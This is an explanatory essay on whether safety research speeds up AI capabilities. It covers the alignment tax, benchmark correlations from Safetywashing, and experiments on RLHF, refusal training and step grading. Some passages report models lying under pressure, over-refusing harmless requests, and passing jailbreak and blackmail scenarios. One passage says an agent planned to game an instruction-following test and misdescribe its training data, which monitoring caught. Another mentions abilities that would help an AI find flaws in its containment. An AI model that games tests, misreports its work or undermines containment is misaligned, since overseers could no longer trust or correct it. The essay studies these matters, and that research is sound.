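Christiano's best-known estimate covers only his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, which included training early language models as well as RLHF. A footnote he added long after the post gives his wild guess that this work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Because the estimate covers one person's work, comparing it directly with Habryka's sixteen weeks makes the disagreement look larger than it was.

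He put himself among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten, and accepted that in some sense he had accelerated it a lot. But he didn't think that bringing a public awakening like ChatGPT forward by a week did major harm. He also thought that safety-minded people had probably done more harm by helping to train language models than by developing RLHF.

### Whether small speed-ups grow

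*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that speeding up AI by even a few days can be harmful because progress compounds, so a small early push makes a large difference later. If every safety researcher excused a small acceleration, these accelerations would also add up.

A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that exponential growth doesn't have this effect. Suppose capability C grows at a rate proportional to its current level (dC/dt = kC) and doubles every year. The field then takes about five days to grow by 1%, so a discovery that raises C by 1% puts it about five days ahead. The gap in capability widens afterwards, but every later milestone still arrives about five days early, whether the discovery comes now or in ten years.

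The author replied that an extra $2 billion growing by 20% a year would become about $12 billion after ten years. But investment elsewhere in the field would also grow, and the commenter maintained that the useful question was how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress.

Another participant thought the compounding argument might hold if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that it accelerates so much that capability would become infinite at a finite date. In the simplest version, dC/dt = kC², the time left until that date is 1/(kC), so raising C by 1% shortens that time by about 1%. That is 72 days if twenty years are left, but about a week if two years are left, so early speed-ups would matter much more than late ones. AI progress might follow such a curve for a time if AI systems did more and more of the research, but neither side had evidence that progress was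 following one when OpenAI developed RLHF.

The point that small effects add up is harder to dismiss. If three or four people each had the effect that Christiano ascribes to himself, together they would have sped up AI by about 1%, which is more than he expects from a tenth of the field. The two guesses are compatible, because his personal estimate includes language-model training and the field was smaller then. But they suggest that averages over all safety researchers can hide a few very influential projects.

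### Redundancy and opportunity cost

By 2026 much of this dispute had moved on to whether safety researchers should help AI systems get better at alignment research. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe one such project at Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research. They want models to reason better about questions that neither experiments nor proofs can settle, many of which arise in planning for advanced AI. They built three tests to measure progress.

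In the largest test, a model rates 1,461 arguments against stated positions, and its ratings are compared with those of experts. Another checks whether a model contradicts itself, for instance by giving a higher probability to two things both being true than to one of them alone. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, mainly about agents that face copies of themselves or accurate predictions of their behavior. On the combined scale, where random guessing scores 0 and the practical maximum is about 91, the best model in August 2026 scored 73.6.

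The commenter on *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* who works on AI and philosophy defends such projects by arguing that an outside project would do little harm, because the companies or their own AI systems would soon have made the same gains in general abilities anyway.

The benefit would be small for the same reason, and the work has an opportunity cost. Suppose a safety researcher spends a year on a general training method that a company would have found a month later. The world gets the method at most a month early, while safety research loses a year of the researcher's time. The lost year is then a stronger reason to avoid the project than the acceleration is. The commenter, who also wrote the post *A simple argument about capabilities externalities versus opportunity costs*, concludes that people should look for work that companies neglect and accept some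 side effects, since most safety research has them.

The post's author suspects that defenders are being inconsistent. They say that improving models' reasoning about alignment is easy because companies have neglected it, but that improving general ability is hard because companies have already made all the easy improvements. It is difficult to see how both can be true if the two abilities overlap.

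The commenter answered that a skill can be mostly shared and still have a neglected part. For example, a model might have learned plenty of mathematics but never had to use it when discussing consciousness or decision theory. While working on a decision-theory dataset, the commenter sometimes saw Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet justify a choice by saying that 0 is greater than 1, and didn't remember either model making such mistakes elsewhere. A few examples might fix such a gap, and they would teach the model almost no new mathematics.

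The results of Cooper and colleagues offer some support to both sides. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 among each company's most generally capable models, so conceptual reasoning seems to improve along with general ability. This raises the question of how much a special effort to improve it would add. But Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not lead their companies' models on this test, though they led on many others, which suggests that conceptual reasoning is at least partly separate from general ability. Neither result shows what would happen if someone trained a model specifically to reason about concepts.

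Capability improvements from safety work are redundant only if companies are already working on the same abilities. The commenter was more worried about abilities that would help an AI seize power but have little commercial use, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to contain it. Nobody is pushing hard for these, so a safety project that accidentally improved them could make a large difference. The post's author added that models whose weights anyone can download may be easier to improve than the leading companies' models, and that improving them could also be dangerous.

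They also disagreed about time. The author said faster progress would cut short efforts including campaigns for a pause and work on verifying how countries use their computers. Another commenter replied that better AI researchers would also do more safety research before the deadline. That helps with experiments, but the author doubted it would help much with getting laws through Congress.

### Work that serves both aims

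In the arguments so far, a gain in capability is a drawback, but one that is small or outweighed by the benefits. Some people consider the gain an advantage in itself. *The case for a negative alignment tax* starts from the usual idea that an aligned system costs more to build than an unaligned one, or performs worse. People call this disadvantage the alignment tax. If an alignment method also makes a system better, the tax is negative, and a company has a selfish reason to adopt the method.

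*Capabilities ∩ alignment research* gives capabilities and safety researchers practical reasons to take an interest in each other's work. It argues that capabilities research is inevitable, or at least hard to slow, because of competition, investment and researchers' enjoyment of it. Alignment offers capabilities researchers many unexplored problems and can help them launch products. Safety researchers who follow capabilities work learn how the newest models behave and have a better chance of getting their methods used in those models.

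In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski (2025) gives a different reason to think that interests converge. He finds it plausible that AI is most likely to cause disaster through "slop", work that looks good but is wrong, rather than by deliberately scheming against people. If companies rely on AI systems to solve alignment and the systems make convincing mistakes, nobody may notice in time. Making the systems more accurate would then improve safety, even though it would also clearly make them more capable.

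How much added capability is worth accepting depends on what the safety work achieves. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computers between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research helps, but someone who shares such assumptions wouldn't give up useful safety work to avoid a few weeks' acceleration. In the same model, promising a fixed share of computing power to safety research before knowing how well it will work has little downside, unless safety research also advances capabilities.

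Christiano compared keeping AI bad at doing what people want, in order to slow it down, to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. That might keep taxes down, but everyone would suffer from the bad tax code in the meantime.

Wanting safety methods to also make models more capable is in tension with the argument from redundancy, because the methods that companies are keenest to adopt are also the ones they are most likely to develop without help. A safety researcher who looks for methods with a negative alignment tax will find it easier to get them adopted, but will often be doing work that a product team would have done a few months later.

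## The case for judging each project by its measured effect

In a series of forum posts in 2022, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argued with colleagues that some safety projects speed up AI and others don't, and that researchers should measure the difference. They count a project as good safety research if it improves safety by more than it improves general ability, whatever it is called.

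They use "general capabilities" to mean abilities that help with many tasks, such as reasoning, planning and prediction, but not specialised ones such as modelling the climate. Their list also includes following clear instructions and being helpful, so they would count much work on instruction-following, one of the simple behaviours in dispute, as capabilities research from the start.

### Progress beyond the trend

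Their main example is anomaly detection, or noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data. A household robot trained in homes without small children would need this skill when it first met a crawling baby. Hendrycks and his colleagues plotted how well various methods detected anomalies against how accurately they classified images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The more accurate methods were usually better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher could make "safety progress" just by building a better classifier.

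They wanted methods that do better than this trend predicts. Their trend line suggested that such methods would be necessary, because on that trend even a classifier with perfect accuracy would score only about 88% at detecting anomalies, where guessing scores 50%.

If safety scores usually rise by b points for each extra point of general ability, then a project that raises safety by ΔS and ability by ΔC improves safety by ΔS − bΔC beyond the trend. With b = 0.5, a method that adds four points of ability and two of safety gains nothing beyond the trend, while one that adds one point of ability and three of safety gains 2.5. Some baseline like this is necessary because there is no natural way to convert points on a mathematics test into points on a safety test.

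A project can pass this test and still do harm. The programme in the toy model of serial and parallel research would look excellent by this measure, even though it left too little time for the serial work. Hendrycks and his colleagues accept that safety might one day require gains in capability. They don't think it does yet, because they see many lines of safety work that hardly increase capability.

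They also accept the commercial argument that safer systems are more likely to reach the market. They think this effect is very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities, though they give no figure. They add that the same worry would rule out even discussing the dangers of AI, since that also attracts attention and investment.

### Splitting truthfulness into parts

Some safety goals combine several properties, and Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend separating them. They divide truthfulness into three:

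- Accuracy means having correct beliefs about the world.
- Calibration means expressing the right amount of confidence. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure.
- Honesty means reporting what the model itself believes.

They class accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety goals. A model that kept getting better at finding the truth would be a general research assistant, and companies would probably use it to build more capable AI. A model can be honest or lie regardless of how well informed it is.

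They treat human preferences in a similar way. People prefer smarter models, so training a model on people's choices between two summaries partly teaches it to summarise well. They recommend teaching models about ethics instead, including wellbeing, promises and fairness, because these carry less information about how to perform tasks in general.

### How to check a safety test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a paper on which Hendrycks was the senior author, developed a way to check whether a safety test mostly measures general ability. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. The method works like this:

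1. Run many models on a range of capability tests. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and the same spread.
3. Find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This technique is called principal component analysis, and the sum is each model's capability score. It captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.
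4. Rank the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety test, with the safest model at the top, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the rankings agree. It is 100% if they are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated.

Here is an invented example with five models, two capability tests and two safety tests. Because there are only two capability tests and their results rise together, the capability score weights them equally.

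| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capability score | Avoiding misconceptions | Resisting manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −1.62 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 45 | −1.43 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 0 | 45 | 75 |
| D | 50 | 75 | 1.43 | 55 | 65 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 1.62 | 60 | 50 |

For n models with no tied ranks, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the misconceptions test, only A and B change places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 90%. On the manipulation test, they add up to 18 and the correlation is 10%. A company could therefore raise its misconceptions score just by training a more capable model, but it couldn't count on this to raise its manipulation score.

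### What the correlations were

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams. Their own capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
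|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| IFEval | Follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit | 57.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| RuLES Red Team | Keeps to rules when a user tries to trick it | 16.1% |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Doesn't comply with harmful requests | −18.2% |
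| HarmBench, human jailbreaks | Doesn't comply when people use tricks to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests correlated highly with general ability, but the name of a test's research area was a poor guide to whether it did. ANLI, an older test of "adversarial robustness" that uses sentences chosen to fool language models, had a correlation of 81.5%, while the jailbreak tests in the same area had negative correlations.

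Among simple behaviours, following easy instructions correlated moderately with capability, but refusing harmful requests did not. This fits the earlier suggestion that training models to follow instructions generalises more widely than training them to refuse, although a correlation across models can't confirm it. Among models that had only been pretrained, the correlation between capability and safety on direct harmful requests was −65.5%, so more capable models were generally less safe. The correlation was much weaker among chat models, which may be because companies train their models to refuse in different ways.

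The exact figures are uncertain. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 70%. These models weren't fully independent, since eight were different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

### Evidence on accuracy, calibration and honesty

The TruthfulQA result supports classing accuracy as a capability, because a test presented as a measure of truthfulness ranked models much as ordinary knowledge tests do. For calibration, the correlation with capability depended on which measure Ren and colleagues used. A direct measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy on a broad knowledge test. For the Brier score, another common measure, the correlation was 95.5%.

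The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. It is the sum of the calibration error and a second term. If a fraction p of a group of answers are right, the second term for that group is p(1 − p). Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.09 (lower is better). The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare two methods of correcting the same model's confidence, if the second term stays the same.

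Honesty is harder to test, because someone has to find out what a model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first gave each model a task that pressured it to misstate a fact, such as writing a misleading press statement. They then asked it neutral questions about the same fact several times. They counted the statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's consistent answer to those questions. Across 27 models, the amount of computing used in training had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty.

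So larger models knew more but were not more honest, as we would expect from the split. But the negative figure may exaggerate the decline. Under this definition, a model can't lie about a fact if it has no consistent belief about it, and the honesty score counts every such case in the model's favour. Smaller models know less, so they have fewer opportunities to lie.

### Later checks on the method

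In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and partly confirmed the earlier findings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour these correlations were negative, so more capable models tended to do worse.

In one question from BBQ, a bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was closer to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests.

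The same study found that tests meant to measure the same safety property often ranked models quite differently, which makes it hard to reduce safety to a single number. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, so a project could improve one safety score while making another worse.

Test format mattered too. Whether two tests both used an AI model to judge free-form answers predicted their agreement better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. This might partly explain why jailbreak tests, which also score free-form answers, agreed so little with capability tests, which mostly have fixed right answers. It can't fully explain this, because MT-Bench uses AI judges and still had a correlation of 78.7%.

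Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. In one of their tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a 71% correlation with scores on a standard knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 16% with those scores, though it had been 85% for the first nine models.

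The correlation also changed in a test of whether models resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. More capable models appeared less safe among 21 models, with a correlation of −44%, but the correlation shrank to −16% among 40. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one company to another. These results suggest that a correlation from a few dozen models depends more on which models were included than on the test itself.

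### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation across models can't establish how a particular safety fix affects ability. Suppose rich companies train larger models and also hire more people to remove stereotypes from them. Scores for fairness and ability would rise together even if removing stereotypes added no ability. Conversely, resistance to jailbreaks might be unrelated to ability across existing models, while one new way of achieving it, such as training a model to reason at length about each request, also made that model better at mathematics. To find out what a fix does, someone has to train a model with it and test the model before and after.

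A high correlation also doesn't mean that the harm is unimportant. More capable chat models were much better at recognising made-up statements in dialogues, with a correlation of 89.2%, but an invented drug dose is still dangerous to the patient who takes it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues conclude only that safety researchers may do more good elsewhere if larger models will fix a problem anyway. Their forum summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, likewise advises safety researchers to work on problems that scale doesn't solve. The value of this advice depends on how long the fix will take and how many people use the faulty systems in the meantime.

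A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good either. A test that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero and measure nothing.

Test scores also miss some ways that safety work could speed up AI. If a project taught a model to refuse harmful requests using a tenth of the usual number of human judgements, the model's mathematics score might not change, but another company could use the same method to teach programming more cheaply. Hendrycks and his colleagues also mention data requirements and computing costs, but their main question is how a method affects a model's general capabilities. A project could pass that test and still confirm the second part of the original claim, about sample efficiency.

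### Deciding before the results are in

Funders have to choose projects before anyone can measure their effects. In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (February 2023), the US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried to write a rule for doing this. In partnership with the grant-makers Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, it offered $20 million over two years for research on making machine-learning systems safe. It excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly as "a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

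The forum announcement *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* described this rule as excluding research with high capabilities externalities. A commenter rightly objected that the rule is narrower. It applies only to the source of the safety gain, not to the project's other effects. A project to improve a household robot's vision in the hope of reducing collisions would be out of scope. A tool for understanding the robot's neural network could qualify even if engineers mostly used it to build more capable robots.

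The programme required applicants to define a safety property precisely and to test whether their system had it. The listed requirements didn't include measuring the effect on general ability. The programme also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend because it has usually done little to improve accuracy.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects. He argues that alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, and that applying the words to research causes problems. Important discoveries often have consequences in several fields. For example, studying the planets led to laws of motion that also apply to everything on Earth. Researchers also disagree about which dangers are realistic, and therefore about which effects are good. Ngo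 thinks most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities work in the sense that matters for very powerful AI, because it improves performance in one narrow area and doesn't carry over to others.

Ngo proposes sorting research by its approach instead. He asks whether it focuses on a system's worst or average behaviour, and whether it tries to understand the system's internal reasoning or only to make the system work. He reserves "alignment research" for work that leans strongly towards the first option in both cases, and "capabilities research" for work that leans strongly towards the second. He compares this with computer security, which in principle is part of writing good software but in practice needs people who look specifically for rare and deliberately caused failures.

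Under this scheme, training a model to follow ordinary instructions more often is close to capabilities research. Searching for the one strange request that makes it describe an injury is closer to alignment research, and explaining why that request works would be closer still. A funder could apply these distinctions to a proposal without waiting for results. But a project classed as alignment research could still improve capabilities a lot, and Ngo accepts that much research is useful for both purposes.

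One commenter preferred to define alignment research as any work whose main goal is to make AI systems aligned. Ngo replied that this definition would encourage funders to reward people for expressing the right motives. It would also leave funders unsure how to classify someone who studies neural networks mainly out of curiosity, even if the work turned out to be very useful for safety.

Ngo's scheme differs most from the measured criterion on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Ngo places it at the alignment end, whereas Critch argues that it helps developers build AI faster. *Safetywashing* can't settle the disagreement because it left out research on model transparency for lack of well-established tests.

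## What fixing simple behaviours has done to general ability

Researchers can measure the alignment tax by testing a model before and after a safety fix. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives the formula:

alignment tax = general score before safety training − general score after it

If a model's score drops from 70% to 65%, the tax is five points, and if it rises to 75%, the tax is minus five. If making AI safe at simple tasks usually made it more capable, the tax would be negative in most of these experiments.

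Some definitions of the tax exclude gains in general ability. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any gain as a tax of zero, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training inevitably causes. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), recommends measuring safety and general performance together instead of assuming a loss.

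A higher score is also ambiguous. The training may have taught the model something new, or it may have made an existing ability easier to use, as it probably did for the question about the capital of France. Researchers can check by giving the original model a better prompt, usually one with a few solved examples (this is few-shot testing; zero-shot testing uses no examples). If the better prompt closes the gap, the training probably added little ability. They can also look at how much training the change took, since a handful of examples can't teach a model much, and at whether the training material contained information the original model lacked.

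### Following instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Forty contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate and ranked the model's attempts. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each stage used between 13,000 and 33,000 requests.

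Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, though the small model was much weaker by other measures. With examples in the prompt, it scored 56% on HellaSwag, which tests the ability to predict how an everyday scene will continue, while the large GPT-3 scored 79%. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, the small model scored 58% and the large one 70%. Before the InstructGPT training, the small model had scored 55% and 59% on the two tests, so the training made it far more useful with almost no change in its ability on them.

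Better prompts gave GPT-3 part of InstructGPT's advantage. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. InstructGPT also followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although its extra training contained very little of either. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could do these things too with more careful prompting. In one of their examples, GPT-3 answered a question about a program on about half its attempts.

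On several standard tests, RLHF made the largest model worse. OpenAI reduced the damage by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage. These are few-shot scores for the model with 175 billion parameters:

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
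| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (what a passage implies) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Fixing simple behaviours lowered scores on some tests and raised them on others. Additional ordinary pretraining, which has nothing to do with safety, recovered much of the lost performance.

Training can also make an ability harder to elicit without removing it. Before applying RLHF, OpenAI trained a version of the model only to imitate the contractors' answers. Without examples in the prompt, this version scored 15.8 on DROP, far below GPT-3's 27.5. With examples, it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3. DROP compares the wording of an answer with a short reference answer, so without examples to show the expected format, the model may have lost points by answering in full sentences.

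In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on models of different sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers in ordinary conversations. In other conversations they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful answer. The researchers compared the models' average scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language before and after RLHF.

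Small models lost a good deal of ability. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot tests but stayed about the same on few-shot tests. If training had taught the large models new knowledge or skills, their few-shot scores should have risen too. More likely, it taught them to do without examples what they could already do with examples. Bai and colleagues also found that models already trained on Python code did better on a programming test after RLHF on ordinary conversation. They suggest a similar explanation, that the models had become better at following instructions in general.

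Size can't be the only reason for the difference between large and small models, because the largest InstructGPT model was bigger than any of Anthropic's and still lost ability until OpenAI mixed in pretraining text. The choice of tests probably mattered too, since Anthropic's seven tests did not include SQuADv2, DROP or translation, where InstructGPT's losses were largest.

The better zero-shot scores more likely came from training the model to be helpful than from training it to be harmless. The two aims often conflicted, and a reward model trained on only one did much worse than chance at predicting people's choices on the other.

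### Avoiding injuries and refusing harmful requests

For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research deliberately chose a narrow behaviour. They wanted a system that would read three sentences of a story and add a fourth without describing a new injury to any character. They trained a separate classifier to estimate the chance that a sentence described such an injury, and left the story-writing model unchanged. The system rejected any sentence with an estimate above about 0.2% and generated another.

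The classifier first learned from about 166,000 story excerpts that people had labelled. The team then attacked it in three rounds and added the successful attacks to its training data:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those examples.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's estimate.

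The final classifier and the version from before the attacks each missed two of 2,447 injuries in ordinary test excerpts, so the extra training made no visible difference there. It did make the classifier harder to fool. The time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. But they still found failures, and Redwood had hoped for a method that could eliminate them.

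People who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones about 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. But the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts and 50–60% of all the sentences the story-writing model proposed, so the model had to write two or more sentences for each one that passed.

This resembles the household robot's motor cut-off. The story-writing model gained no ability because nobody retrained it. The classifier learned only to recognise injuries in fiction.

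Training a model itself to refuse can reduce its general ability much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, going through the set five times. In one version, the same short piece of reasoning came before every refusal, and in the other, the reasoning was long and specific to the request. They then measured the model's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new requests.

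| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on curt refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The curt refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before it learned to reason at length. The reasoned refusals reduced accuracy much less but removed only about half of the harmful answers. Curt refusals caused the same large loss of accuracy on the science test in two other reasoning models.

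The 31-point fall may have happened because the model learned to think only briefly about mathematics problems, rather than because it lost much of its ability. All 1,000 curt examples showed it thinking briefly and then stopping.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, provide evidence for an explanation of this kind. They trained a smaller model from the same family, with seven billion parameters, on the same curt refusals, and its average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. They then had the original model rewrite the refusals and the reasoning in its own words, and trained a fresh copy on the result. This copy scored 48.7% on the reasoning tests, and its average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the first copy. Over three quarters of the loss had therefore come from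 the way the examples were written. Rewriting recovered more than half of the loss with a second set of safety data, but only about a fifth with a third.

They also found that ten examples were enough to make a model refuse effectively. Ten examples are too few to teach a model what is dangerous about explosives or stolen passwords, so it must have learned this earlier, and the training led it to apply what it had learned.

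The reasoning scores need some caution because the tests limited the model to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its thinking and answer combined. Even before safety training, the reasoning model scored only 28.7% on a broad knowledge test, half the score of a comparable model without reasoning training. It may have been reaching the token limit before it finished, in which case some of the measured changes reflect the length of the models' reasoning as well as its quality.

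### Checking each step of a solution

Correct reasoning depends much more directly on a model's ability than refusal does, since refusal concerns which requests the model will carry out. Safety researchers have reasons to work on reasoning too. One reason is that a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, and training that rewards only the final answer also rewards the faulty reasoning.

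In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) compared reward models trained on final answers with reward models trained on a person's judgement of every step. They argued that grading steps was better for alignment because it makes the reasoning easier for people to follow and rewards reasoning they approve of. Besides safety, they also wanted to improve the models' mathematics.

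The system worked as follows:

1. A version of GPT-4 that had not gone through RLHF wrote many solutions to each problem, one step per line.
2. People marked individual steps as right, wrong or unclear. They marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.
3. A reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was right. Its score for a whole solution was the product of these probabilities.
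4. On new problems, the system submitted whichever solution had the highest score.

Multiplying the probabilities means one bad step can give a whole solution a low score. If four steps each have a 99% chance of being right and the fifth has a 30% chance, the solution scores about 0.29.

The system solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. A second test used questions from American school examinations and mathematics competitions published too recently to be in the pretraining text. The system made 100 attempts at each question, and choosing among them by step grades gave the correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

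These reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison wasn't entirely fair. In a smaller experiment with matched data, where the large step-grading model replaced the human graders, grading steps still worked better. An earlier study of primary-school mathematics had found little difference between the methods, so the advantage may depend on problems being hard enough.

Lightman and colleagues call the result a negative alignment tax. Whether it was a new ability depends on whether we count the reward model as part of the system. The researchers never used the reward model to retrain the model that wrote the solutions, so that model's ability didn't change. But suppose it has a 1% chance of solving some problem on each attempt. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A perfect checker would find a correct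 solution whenever there was one, so the two models together would solve the problem about 63% of the time instead of 1%. The first model's occasional success would be of little use without a way to recognise it, and the reward model had to learn how to do that.

Other people adopted step grading mainly to get better answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists it among the ways to make an existing model more capable, and estimates that it improves on grading final answers by about 8%. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) names four later methods that produce the step grades automatically instead of relying on paid human graders. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites the OpenAI result to justify a program that checks the arithmetic and sources in answers about company finances. These papers are good evidence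 that a method motivated partly by safety spread, but they don't show how long other researchers would have taken to develop it.

### Ten alignment failures in small models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers a wider range of behaviours than any of these experiments. In it, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in open models with two to seven billion parameters. The faults included deception, invented facts, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor, and built on whatever worked.

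The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. They closed the least for sycophancy and the most for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In all ten cases, the improvement carried over to a safety test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also checked every method on three tests of ability: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics and IFEval for instruction-following. They rejected any method that made the model clearly worse on any of them. Among the ten winning methods, knowledge scores stayed level or rose for eight, and mathematics scores did so for seven. The largest falls in mathematics were ten points for the model trained not to exploit scoring flaws and five points for the one trained to avoid social bias.

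Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single fall was statistically significant. The test had only 200 prompts, so a method could pass with a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points, and Chen and colleagues say the check only "rules out a collapse". But if the fixes had no effect and the results were independent, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The ten cases shared five models and the same prompts, so the results weren't fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

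The researchers' scoring of the agents may have contributed. An agent received no credit for preserving ability beyond the minimum, so it had no reason to reject a method that improved safety but lowered instruction-following by ten points. One agent planned to use training data that resembled the instruction-following test and describe it as generic, apparently to recover some of the lost points by cheating. The monitoring system caught this, and none of the winning methods involved cheating.

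The fixes probably taught the models little. The rules forbade the agents to use answers from a stronger model, so most methods trained a model on text it had written itself. The best method against deception trained the model to give the same answers under pressure that it gave when asked plainly. The model already knew the facts and only had to learn to keep stating them. The models are also small, below the size at which Bai and colleagues began to see gains, so larger models might lose less of their ability to follow instructions.

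### Training for safety and reasoning at once

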